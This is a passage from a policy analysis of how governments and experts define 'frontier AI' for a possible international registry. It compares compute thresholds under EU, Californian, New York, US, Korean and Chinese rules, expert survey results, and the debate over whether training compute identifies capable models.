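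Self-selection works for the Hiroshima framework largely because being listed has few consequences. A small firm gains from appearing with its name and logo on the same OECD page as OpenAI, and it only has to complete one questionnaire. If governments attached inspections or fees to a listing, that firm would probably stay away, and so might the large developers that the registry was for.

The questionnaire is more useful to a registry than the list of reporters. In June 2026, the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared it with the EU's AI Act and the accompanying code of practice. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80 per cent of the version 2.0 questions address topics that the EU rules also cover. Of those, 58 per cent have strong or partial alignment with the rules, which is a little under half of all the questions. A registry could reuse them if it took its entry rule from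 elsewhere.

Asking participants the same questions also doesn't ensure that they use terms in the same way. The French business magazine Alliancy attended the launch of version 2.0. Its article *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called the first year's 25 reports a modest result and observed that participants still used the same vocabulary in different senses.

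### The wording of the summits and the UN

Governments did define "frontier" at the AI safety summits, but without a numerical threshold. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 governments described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. They also included some narrow AI that could cause harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading companies adopted almost the same description for their Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but they left out narrow AI and covered systems as well as models. Developer C's model, trained mostly on security work, therefore has a better claim to be frontier AI under the Bletchley wording than under the Seoul wording.

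| Text | Term | Required capability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, 2023 | Advanced AI systems | Among the "most advanced" | Voluntary guidance |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Frontier AI | At least that of the most advanced models of the day | Political declaration |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Frontier AI | At least that of the most advanced models | Voluntary company promises |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | General-purpose AI | Can perform a wide variety of tasks | Scientific review |
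| UN Scientific Panel, 2025 | AI | None | Mandate from the General Assembly |

"Match or exceed" can be read in at least two ways. If the comparison is with the best models of November 2023, any model as good as the GPT-4 of that time will always count as frontier AI, and the list will keep growing. If the comparison is with the best models available now, a model drops off the list as soon as a clearly better one appears, which, taken literally, could leave a single entry. Most people who use the term presumably mean something in between, such as models close to the best, but a registry's rules would have to specify how close.

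The scientific bodies have avoided this difficulty by choosing wider subjects. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers general-purpose AI, whether or not it is at the frontier. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers all non-military AI. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026 and, according to the OECD, draws on resources such as the OECD's AI incidents monitor. A wide subject suits a review of the evidence because reviewers can concentrate on the most capable models without naming them, but the keeper of a registry has to name the models it covers.

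Officials often use the terms interchangeably. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the OECD's summary of a session it held with the UK's AI Security Institute at the Paris summit in February 2025, uses "advanced AI systems" and "frontier AI" to mean the same thing. This rarely matters in conversation, but a registry of general-purpose AI could have hundreds of entries, while a registry of frontier AI could have a few dozen.

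### What experts think about thresholds

The OECD has also surveyed experts on what a threshold should look like, together with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and the University of Oxford. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited (43.8 per cent) responded between mid-September and mid-October 2024. Of those invited, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of experts and 111 were AI researchers from outside it. Respondents rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In a separate public consultation, 45 participants answered open questions.

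These average scores bear most directly on a registry:

| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be updated periodically | 1.47 |
| Thresholds should be internationally harmonised | 1.14 |
| Different thresholds should play different roles and use different measures | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
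| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two tiers of compute threshold | 0.24 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The score of 1.14 for international harmonisation is encouraging for a shared definition, but respondents were agreeing with a mild statement, that thresholds in different countries should "as much as possible, be set in similar ways". This does not require every country to use the same number, and the EU's and California's compute thresholds, which differ tenfold, could already be called similar. Harmonisation also scored lower than several other qualities, including enforceability (1.46) and having an explicit justification (1.42). In the public consultation, where participants chose their own topics, one person called for global harmonisation.

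#### Compute

Respondents leaned against a single compute threshold, with a mean of −0.53, about halfway between neutral and "somewhat disagree". This is hard to interpret, because those who disagreed may have wanted two thresholds or none. The statement in favour of at least two tiers had a mean of only 0.24. These two statements drew the highest shares of "I don't know" answers in the survey, at 12.4 per cent for the single threshold and 13.7 per cent for the tiers.

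The respondents disagreed with each other most about whether any threshold should use compute. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, was 0.97, the largest for any of the 98 statements. It was only slightly larger than the 0.958 for the statement that capability thresholds should decide whether to pause development.

There was far more agreement among respondents, at 1.20, that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Similarly, 26 consultation participants wanted compute thresholds only alongside other kinds of threshold, while three thought compute was enough by itself and four strongly opposed using it.

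A registry would use a threshold for a more modest purpose, to decide which developers must supply information. Respondents mildly agreed that a company whose model exceeds a compute threshold should notify an independent public body (0.79) or the government (0.65).

Private-sector respondents were less supportive of using compute to identify systems that need further scrutiny. They averaged −0.167, which is close to neutral rather than a rejection, while everyone else averaged 0.788. The comparison may rest on very few people. All five private-sector averages in Schuett and colleagues' comparison of sectors fit a group of 12, and all five averages for the other respondents fit a group of 33. Larger groups could produce the same figures, but it would take some coincidence.

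The two groups also differed on whether open-weight models should have separate thresholds. The private sector leaned against this (−0.417) and the others leaned in favour (0.515).

#### Alternatives to compute, and who should decide

Respondents were more comfortable with thresholds based on a model's capabilities (1.13) than with thresholds based on compute (0.28). But they also agreed that the limitations of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21). They supported thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm (1.07), but doubted that anyone could estimate either reliably (1.23).

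The OECD's Paris session discussed why such estimates are difficult. Aviation regulators can put a number on acceptable risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than about once in a billion flight-hours. Some participants pointed out that frontier AI is new by definition, has little history of accidents and can be put to almost any use. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

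Schuett and colleagues found strong opposition to letting AI companies alone set the thresholds (−1.43) and weaker opposition to letting governments alone set them (−0.42). Respondents preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08), and they wanted input from intergovernmental organisations (1.19). They were more worried about conflicts of interest (1.54) than about almost anything else in the survey. An OECD or UN registry would face the same objection if the companies on it set its entry rule.

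#### Limits of the survey

Schuett and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative". Every question was optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 per statement at the start to about 113 at the end. Of those who gave a location, 61 per cent lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France, which is a narrow base for a rule that every UN member might have to accept. Respondents may have understood the key terms differently. The survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, so it may have encouraged respondents to assume that they were.

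The survey offers limited evidence about a registry because it defined a threshold for respondents as a point above which a developer needs to take additional measures to reduce risk. A registry's threshold would only decide who has to register. Someone who thinks compute is too crude a reason to restrict a model might still accept it as a reason to ask the developer a few questions, but the survey included no statement about registration to test this.

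## What do existing laws count as frontier AI?

Most laws that single out frontier AI define it by training compute. The EU sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California, New York and South Korea set it at 10²⁶. The US federal government uses a classified test of hacking ability, and China registers AI services open to the public whether or not they run on an advanced model. Unlike the OECD and G7 texts, several of these rules require developers to file information with a government, so they come closest to a tested rule for deciding what belongs in a registry.

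| Rule | Measure and value | Unit covered | Duty to notify or register | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Capabilities that match the most advanced models; presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Model | Notify the European Commission within two weeks | In force; duties have applied since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Model and developer | No registration; publish a report on each model | In force since 1 January 2026 |
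| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue | Model and developer | Large developers file a disclosure statement | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Classified benchmark of cyber capability | Model | None; developers may offer access | In effect; threshold not public |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Model | Report to the Department of Commerce | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
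| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus further conditions | System | Submit results of risk management to the ministry | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| China, generative AI measures | Open to the public and able to influence opinion | Service | File with the internet regulator | In force since August 2023 |
| United Kingdom | None | None | None | No statutory definition |

### The European Union

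The AI Act calls its top category "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This wording is similar to the Bletchley Declaration's and just as unclear about how close to the best a model has to be. To make the test usable, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

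The legal test is therefore capability, and compute is only evidence of it. A provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market) can try to rebut the presumption. It must argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks despite exceeding the threshold. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can reject the argument.

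The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider, including the model's parameter count, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, contrasts this power with the laws of California and New York, which have no explicit provision for designating a model based on its qualities.

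Developer C in the earlier example, whose small model was the best at hacking, could therefore come under the EU rules despite using only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the Commission would first have to show that C's model was general-purpose. Its guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. They exempt models that meet both conditions but can only do a narrow task, such as transcribing speech. If C's model could find software flaws and do little else, it might be exempt for the same reason.

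#### When a provider has to notify

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Providers usually know in advance, because they have to reserve chips long before a large training run ends, and the guidelines expect them to estimate the total before the main run starts. The Commission may therefore hear about a model months before anyone can test it, and a provider that wants to rebut the presumption then can offer only forecasts of the model's abilities.

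Under the guidelines, total compute includes the main training run, later fine-tuning by the provider and the generation of synthetic training data, which is text or other material that one model produces for training another. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and do not bind the courts.

#### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies adapt somebody else's model, and a registry could fill up with near-copies if they had to register every adapted version. The guidelines address this by treating a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the compute used for the original.

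Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the limit for a modification is a third of that, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A bank that uses 10²¹ FLOP to teach the model to answer customers' questions is far below the limit and does not have to notify the Commission. A rival laboratory that trains the model further with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the limit and must notify the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model of its own. If the modifier cannot find out how much compute the original took, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

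The ratio is easy to apply, but it measures the compute used to modify a model, not the effect of the modification. Someone could strip the safeguards from an open-weight model with a tiny fraction of the original compute and would not count as a provider under the guidelines.

#### The EU's list

Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. This is the closest provision here to a registry of frontier AI, because the Act also sets criteria for inclusion and requires developers to report models that meet them. An international registry could copy most of this design, but it would need to add models that their developers have never offered in the EU, since the Commission's list would not include them.

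The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. In May 2026, Sexton still gave 10²⁵ as the threshold.

### California and New York

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts to draft a policy framework (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The current law, SB 53, kept the compute threshold but replaced the training cost threshold with one based on the company's revenue.

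AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, gives three nested definitions. A "foundation model" is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A "large frontier developer" has trained or started training a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

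A company also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. Its size category can change every January, so a company whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million has heavier duties the following year, even if its model is the same.

#### What a California developer has to disclose

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to register. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model, with the following information:

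- the developer's website and a way to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

Large developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models in-house, normally every three months. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

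These reports would make decent registry entries. But each developer publishes its reports on its own website, so an official compiling a full list would already have to know which websites to visit. The reports also don't have to include the amount of training compute, the one fact that determines whether the law applies. Outsiders can't check whether a developer that publishes a report is in fact a frontier developer, and they have no easy way to find developers that should have published a report but didn't.

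#### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

According to AGORA's copy of the statute, SB 53 adds up the compute from a model's first training run and from later changes to it, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It has no equivalent of the EU's one-third ratio. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb, a travel company that makes heavy use of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tunes Qwen for customer service, and Qwen's original training compute counts towards Airbnb's total, Airbnb could be a frontier developer. It might not know this, because Alibaba hadn't disclosed the compute.

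Curl thinks that SB 53 probably counts the original compute. But the law's definition of a frontier developer seems to exclude that compute, because it refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and Airbnb would have used only the small amount needed for fine-tuning. That reading would exempt Airbnb, but Curl warns that it would also let companies build products near the frontier on open-weight models with little oversight. SB 1047 avoided the question with a separate threshold for fine-tuning, of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million, which SB 53 dropped.

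As a compromise, Curl proposes counting all the compute but restricting the category to companies with a substantial business in developing AI. The law would then probably exclude Airbnb but still cover Google. However, it would have to define a "substantial" AI business, which is no easier than defining a frontier model.

Distillation is a similar problem. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model can come close to the large one's abilities with much less compute. Curl suggests that officials may have to add the large model's compute to the small model's. The EU guidelines partly do this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, whereas SB 53 does not mention synthetic data.

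#### California's yearly review

The state's Department of Technology must review the three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. It must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before training starts. Respondents to the OECD survey also ranked outside verification near the top, so a registry could reasonably borrow these criteria.

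The review may also matter to an international registry because, if governments agreed on a shared threshold, the department would have to take it into account. But the department can only make recommendations, and changing the threshold in SB 53 would require a new law. The department must also align with any definition in a federal law or regulation, where this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53, but SB 53 gives no such priority to an international standard.

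#### New York's register of developers

New York's RAISE Act goes further than California's law by creating a filing duty. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It aligns some key definitions with California's but differs elsewhere, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports.

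One departure is that a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with New York's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the contents as the company's identity and contact details, plus its ownership if it is privately or closely held. These developers also share the department's costs.

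New York will have a government register for frontier AI, but its entries describe companies rather than individual models. A company with one frontier model would file much the same statement as a company with six. Only large developers file, so Developer B in the earlier example, with a model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue of $300 million, would be missing from the register even though its model is above the state's compute threshold.

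The new office that runs the register can write rules to implement the Act, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes. It could settle some of Curl's questions about fine-tuning without waiting for the legislature, and its answers might differ from California's. If they did, the two states would have different lists of frontier AI despite using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

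Other American legislators have borrowed the same thresholds. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's HB 286, which used 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would cover developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations. Its original text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of its sponsors now plans to let stronger state laws stand. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session opens in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

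### The US federal government

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the US Department of Commerce when they were training, or planning to train, a "dual-use foundation model", which it defined by the serious risks such a model could pose to security, health or safety. Until Commerce worked out better technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if its training data was mainly biological sequences. McKernon and colleagues used the same two thresholds in their worked example of a registry. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

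President Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. By then, one worry was that frontier models could find long-overlooked flaws in important software. In April, Anthropic had restricted its new model, Mythos, to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences first, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

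The new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), drops compute as a criterion. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

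Everything that follows from the designation is voluntary. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing or permit requirement. It creates no duty to notify anyone and does not mention a list.

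#### Has the government set the threshold?

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to produce the benchmark and the voluntary framework. In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order itself did not define "covered frontier model". On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A month later the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found that "covered frontier model" still had no public definition.

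The August announcement was about the framework, while the threshold is part of the benchmark, a separate task in the order. The threshold probably exists, since it would be odd to finalise a procedure for covered models without knowing which models it covered. Nobody outside the government and perhaps a few companies can confirm that or tell what the threshold is. It may also change without notice, because the order requires the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmark.

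Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House has no plans to release the details. The column defends this. Early knowledge of what new models can do might help the government with attack and defence in cyberspace, and the government would want to keep that knowledge private anyway. It is also harder to train a model for a secret test. But as the column concedes, nobody approves medicines or cars by secret tests, and doing so would inspire little confidence.

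The Federation of American Scientists objects more to the NSA director both helping to set the standard and deciding whether a model meets it, which leaves outside experts no chance to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently, while the agencies keep the final decision. This would make the designations more credible to Americans with clearance, but it would do little to reassure a foreign government that had to rely on them.

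A registry would have trouble using this rule even if everyone trusted the NSA. A developer can calculate its training compute, but it has to ask whether its model passes a test it hasn't seen, and the framework may not be open to every developer. Semafor cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper AI software. If so, a Chinese or European model with the same hacking ability might never receive the label.

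The Congressional Research Service adds that coverage would have gaps if large developers declined to take part or if the criteria were too narrow. It also says that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The order imposes no duties, but that does not reliably show how much power the government has over a particular model.

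CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditing, and that each is to hire an external auditor by the end of December. The accord applies to whoever signed it, including Nvidia, which mostly makes chips. It therefore avoids the problem of defining frontier AI, much as the Hiroshima framework does.

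### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold set by presidential decree, and to submit the results to the science ministry. The decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced the system's technology is and how seriously the system could affect people's lives, safety and basic rights.

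Under these conditions, reaching the compute threshold is necessary but not sufficient in South Korea, whereas in the EU a model can qualify below the threshold if the Commission designates it. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would automatically have to notify the EU, but it could still argue in South Korea that its system fell outside the category.

China has operated a register since 2023. Its interim measures on generative AI require a company to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and complete a security assessment if it offers the public a generative service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the process, and it counted 302 at the end of 2024. Products that only call a listed model register with a local office through a simpler process.

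The Chinese entry rule doesn't depend on capability, so a provincial broadcaster's chatbot can be on the list beside DeepSeek's. The measures don't apply to a company that develops a model and uses it only in-house, however powerful the model is, or to services that are not available to the public in mainland China. The list has hundreds of entries and regular updates, which is good evidence that a government can run a large public register of AI. To identify which entries are at the frontier, China would have to collect more information about each one.

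The United Kingdom has no statutory definition of frontier AI, although it hosted the summit that produced the Bletchley wording. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and can decide case by case which ones are worth testing. The country would therefore have no legal category to use in a federated registry, but if governments agreed on a definition, it would not have to amend an existing law.

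### What would a common number settle?

If the EU raised its presumption threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP to match California's, Developer A in the earlier example, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would fall below it, and the EU and California would agree on both A and B. This difference is about a number, and negotiators could settle it quickly if they had the political will. They could equally well choose 10²⁵ or 3 × 10²⁵.

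Differences in how to count compute, like the earlier one over fine-tuning, are of the same type but take more work to resolve. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. If California officials left it out, the same model could exceed the common threshold in the EU but not in California. Governments could prevent this with a shared counting manual, which would also need a ratio for fine-tuned models.

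The EU has no revenue test for systemic-risk models, which in practice works like a threshold of zero, so governments could treat revenue as another number to agree on. A registry would have good reason to choose zero. California reserves its heavier duties for large companies partly to spare small ones, but a short registration form is much less of a burden than a full safety framework.

No shared number would reconcile a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a score on a hacking test, as C's model showed. Secrecy makes it even harder to align the definitions. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts the classified American process with the EU's published criteria. Other governments could not adopt the NSA's threshold unless the United States told them what it was.

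The unit listed also differs. The EU would list models, New York would list companies and China would list services. Adjusting New York's revenue threshold would change how many companies are on its register, but the entries would still be for companies such as OpenAI, not models such as GPT-4.

Agreeing on a compute threshold also leaves open who makes the final decision. In California, developers add up their own compute, and the total determines whether they are covered. The Commission can accept a developer's rebuttal for a model above the threshold or designate a model below it, and the NSA director decides on the basis of tests that the developer may not have seen. Two governments could agree on 10²⁶ FLOP, count it in the same way and still publish different lists, because the Commission had accepted one developer's rebuttal and designated another developer's smaller model. A registry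 could record such decisions next to the compute figure, or use the figure alone as its entry rule and leave exceptions to national law.

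## Does training compute identify the right models?

Training compute is a reasonably good first filter for a registry but a poor definition of the frontier. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and a developer can work out the figure before anyone can test the model. But some later models are better than earlier ones that were trained with more compute, and two officials can reach different totals for the same model unless they agree on what to count.

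### How to estimate it

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. *Active parameters* are the ones that process a given token. In a dense model, all parameters are active. A *mixture of experts* sends each token through only part of the network, so its active parameters can be a small share of the total.

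Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has 49 billion active parameters. Each training token therefore takes 6 × 49 × 10⁹ operations, or 2.94 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ at about 340 trillion.

An outsider who doesn't know the token count can't tell whether Mistral Large 4 is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, because plausible counts give estimates on both sides of it. The model's training compute would be 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it was trained on 16 trillion tokens, the size of the largest training set that McKernon and colleagues knew of in 2024. But the annex to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI (2025) describes two small language models trained on 36 trillion tokens, which would put Mistral Large 4 at 1.06 × 10²⁵. The model would need more than nine times that many tokens to reach California's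 threshold of 10²⁶, so its main training run very probably stayed below that.

The annex also allows developers to calculate compute from their hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50 per cent of that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about 23 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A cloud company that rents out the chips would have most of these figures even without access to the model.

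Under the guidelines, an estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold. This margin of error affects only models close to the threshold.

Using the wrong parameter count causes a much larger error. The annex gives the short formula only for some dense models, and specifies total parameters. Applied to a mixture-of-experts model with 500 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active, the formula would give a result ten times too high, the same factor that separates the EU's and California's thresholds. A shared rule should therefore specify active parameters, or use the number of operations the chips performed.

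### The case for compute

The main arguments for and against compute thresholds date from 2024. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that compute was the most suitable measure available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. A developer can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design or data.

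Training also costs more as compute increases. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run cost about $7 million, and for a 10²⁶ FLOP run about $70 million. A high threshold therefore leaves out most universities and start-ups.

The link between compute and capability is the most important part of Heim and Koessler's case, and they expected it to be the most controversial. Researchers have found regular relationships, called *scaling laws*, between a model's training compute and its *loss*, which measures how wrong its predictions are. More compute lowers the loss, a model with a lower loss tends to do better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can usually cause more harm. Heim and Koessler accept that each link is loose, and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

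For that reason they would use a compute threshold only as an initial filter. They argue that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. A model above the threshold would require notification and testing, and the test results would help determine which safeguards it needed. Similarly, the EU already requires a risk assessment from any online platform with at least 45 million monthly users there, although the number of users is a poor measure of how harmful a particular platform is.

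Registration is a very light duty, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) uses it as an example of a rule that can work with a poor proxy. A developer that registers a harmless model loses little, and the government learns much more about who is building what. The paper's reasoning implies that a government should carefully analyze the costs and benefits before using the same compute threshold to stop a company from deploying a model.

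This is a good answer to the complaint that compute thresholds include harmless models. It doesn't help with dangerous or very capable models below the threshold, and missing those is the worse mistake for a registry. Registering a model unnecessarily takes somebody an afternoon of paperwork, whereas officials may not know that a missing model exists. If the duties stay light, governments could set the threshold fairly low so that the registry misses fewer models.

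### Hooker's case against it

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. She was then head of the research lab at Cohere, which develops language models.

Much of Hooker's evidence concerns small models that had overtaken large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 easily outperformed Falcon, which had 180 billion. Hooker credits better data, fine-tuning and other techniques that add little or nothing to training compute.

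These comparisons count parameters rather than compute, so they are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look. A small model can use more compute than a large one if its developer trains it on more text. In the European Commission's annex, a language model with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion took only 7.5 × 10²². The small models in Hooker's examples were also well behind the best models of 2024. Her evidence shows that a given level of ability takes less compute each year, as Heim and Koessler also say, but it doesn't show that a developer could match the best models of the day with very little compute.

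Some of her other objections are harder to answer. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Researchers were poor at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, so nobody could show that a threshold was in the right place. A threshold also treats two models with the same compute alike, even if only one has had safety training.

Compute needs also vary by field. Models for biology and computer code typically need less than general chatbots, while models that cover many languages need more. A single threshold could therefore burden a developer that serves speakers of many languages and miss Developer C in the earlier example, whose model was the best at hacking. President Biden's order tried to solve this with its lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Hooker points out that one model soon exceeded that threshold sixfold without clearly posing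 more risk than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

Heim and Koessler were also unsure whether training compute identifies the right models in biology. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would bring in many developers. There was also little research on whether scaling laws held for such tools. To include specialised models, a registry would probably need a separate way of finding them.

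Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a short version for policymakers, also asks governments to define more clearly how developers should count FLOP. Heim and Koessler likewise want other measures alongside compute and expect thresholds to change. They disagree with Hooker mostly about whether a crude filter is worth having in the meantime, which it probably is for a registry.

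### What GPT-5 changed

Later evidence supports Hooker's claim that training compute does not reflect important improvements. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed its predecessor GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, says GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to take less compute to train than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that if GPT-5 had continued the earlier trend, its main training run alone would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP.

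The reason is how developers divide their compute. *Pre-training* is the main training run, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. *Post-training* is everything the developer does to the model afterwards, including *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to good results. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. With these methods, a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

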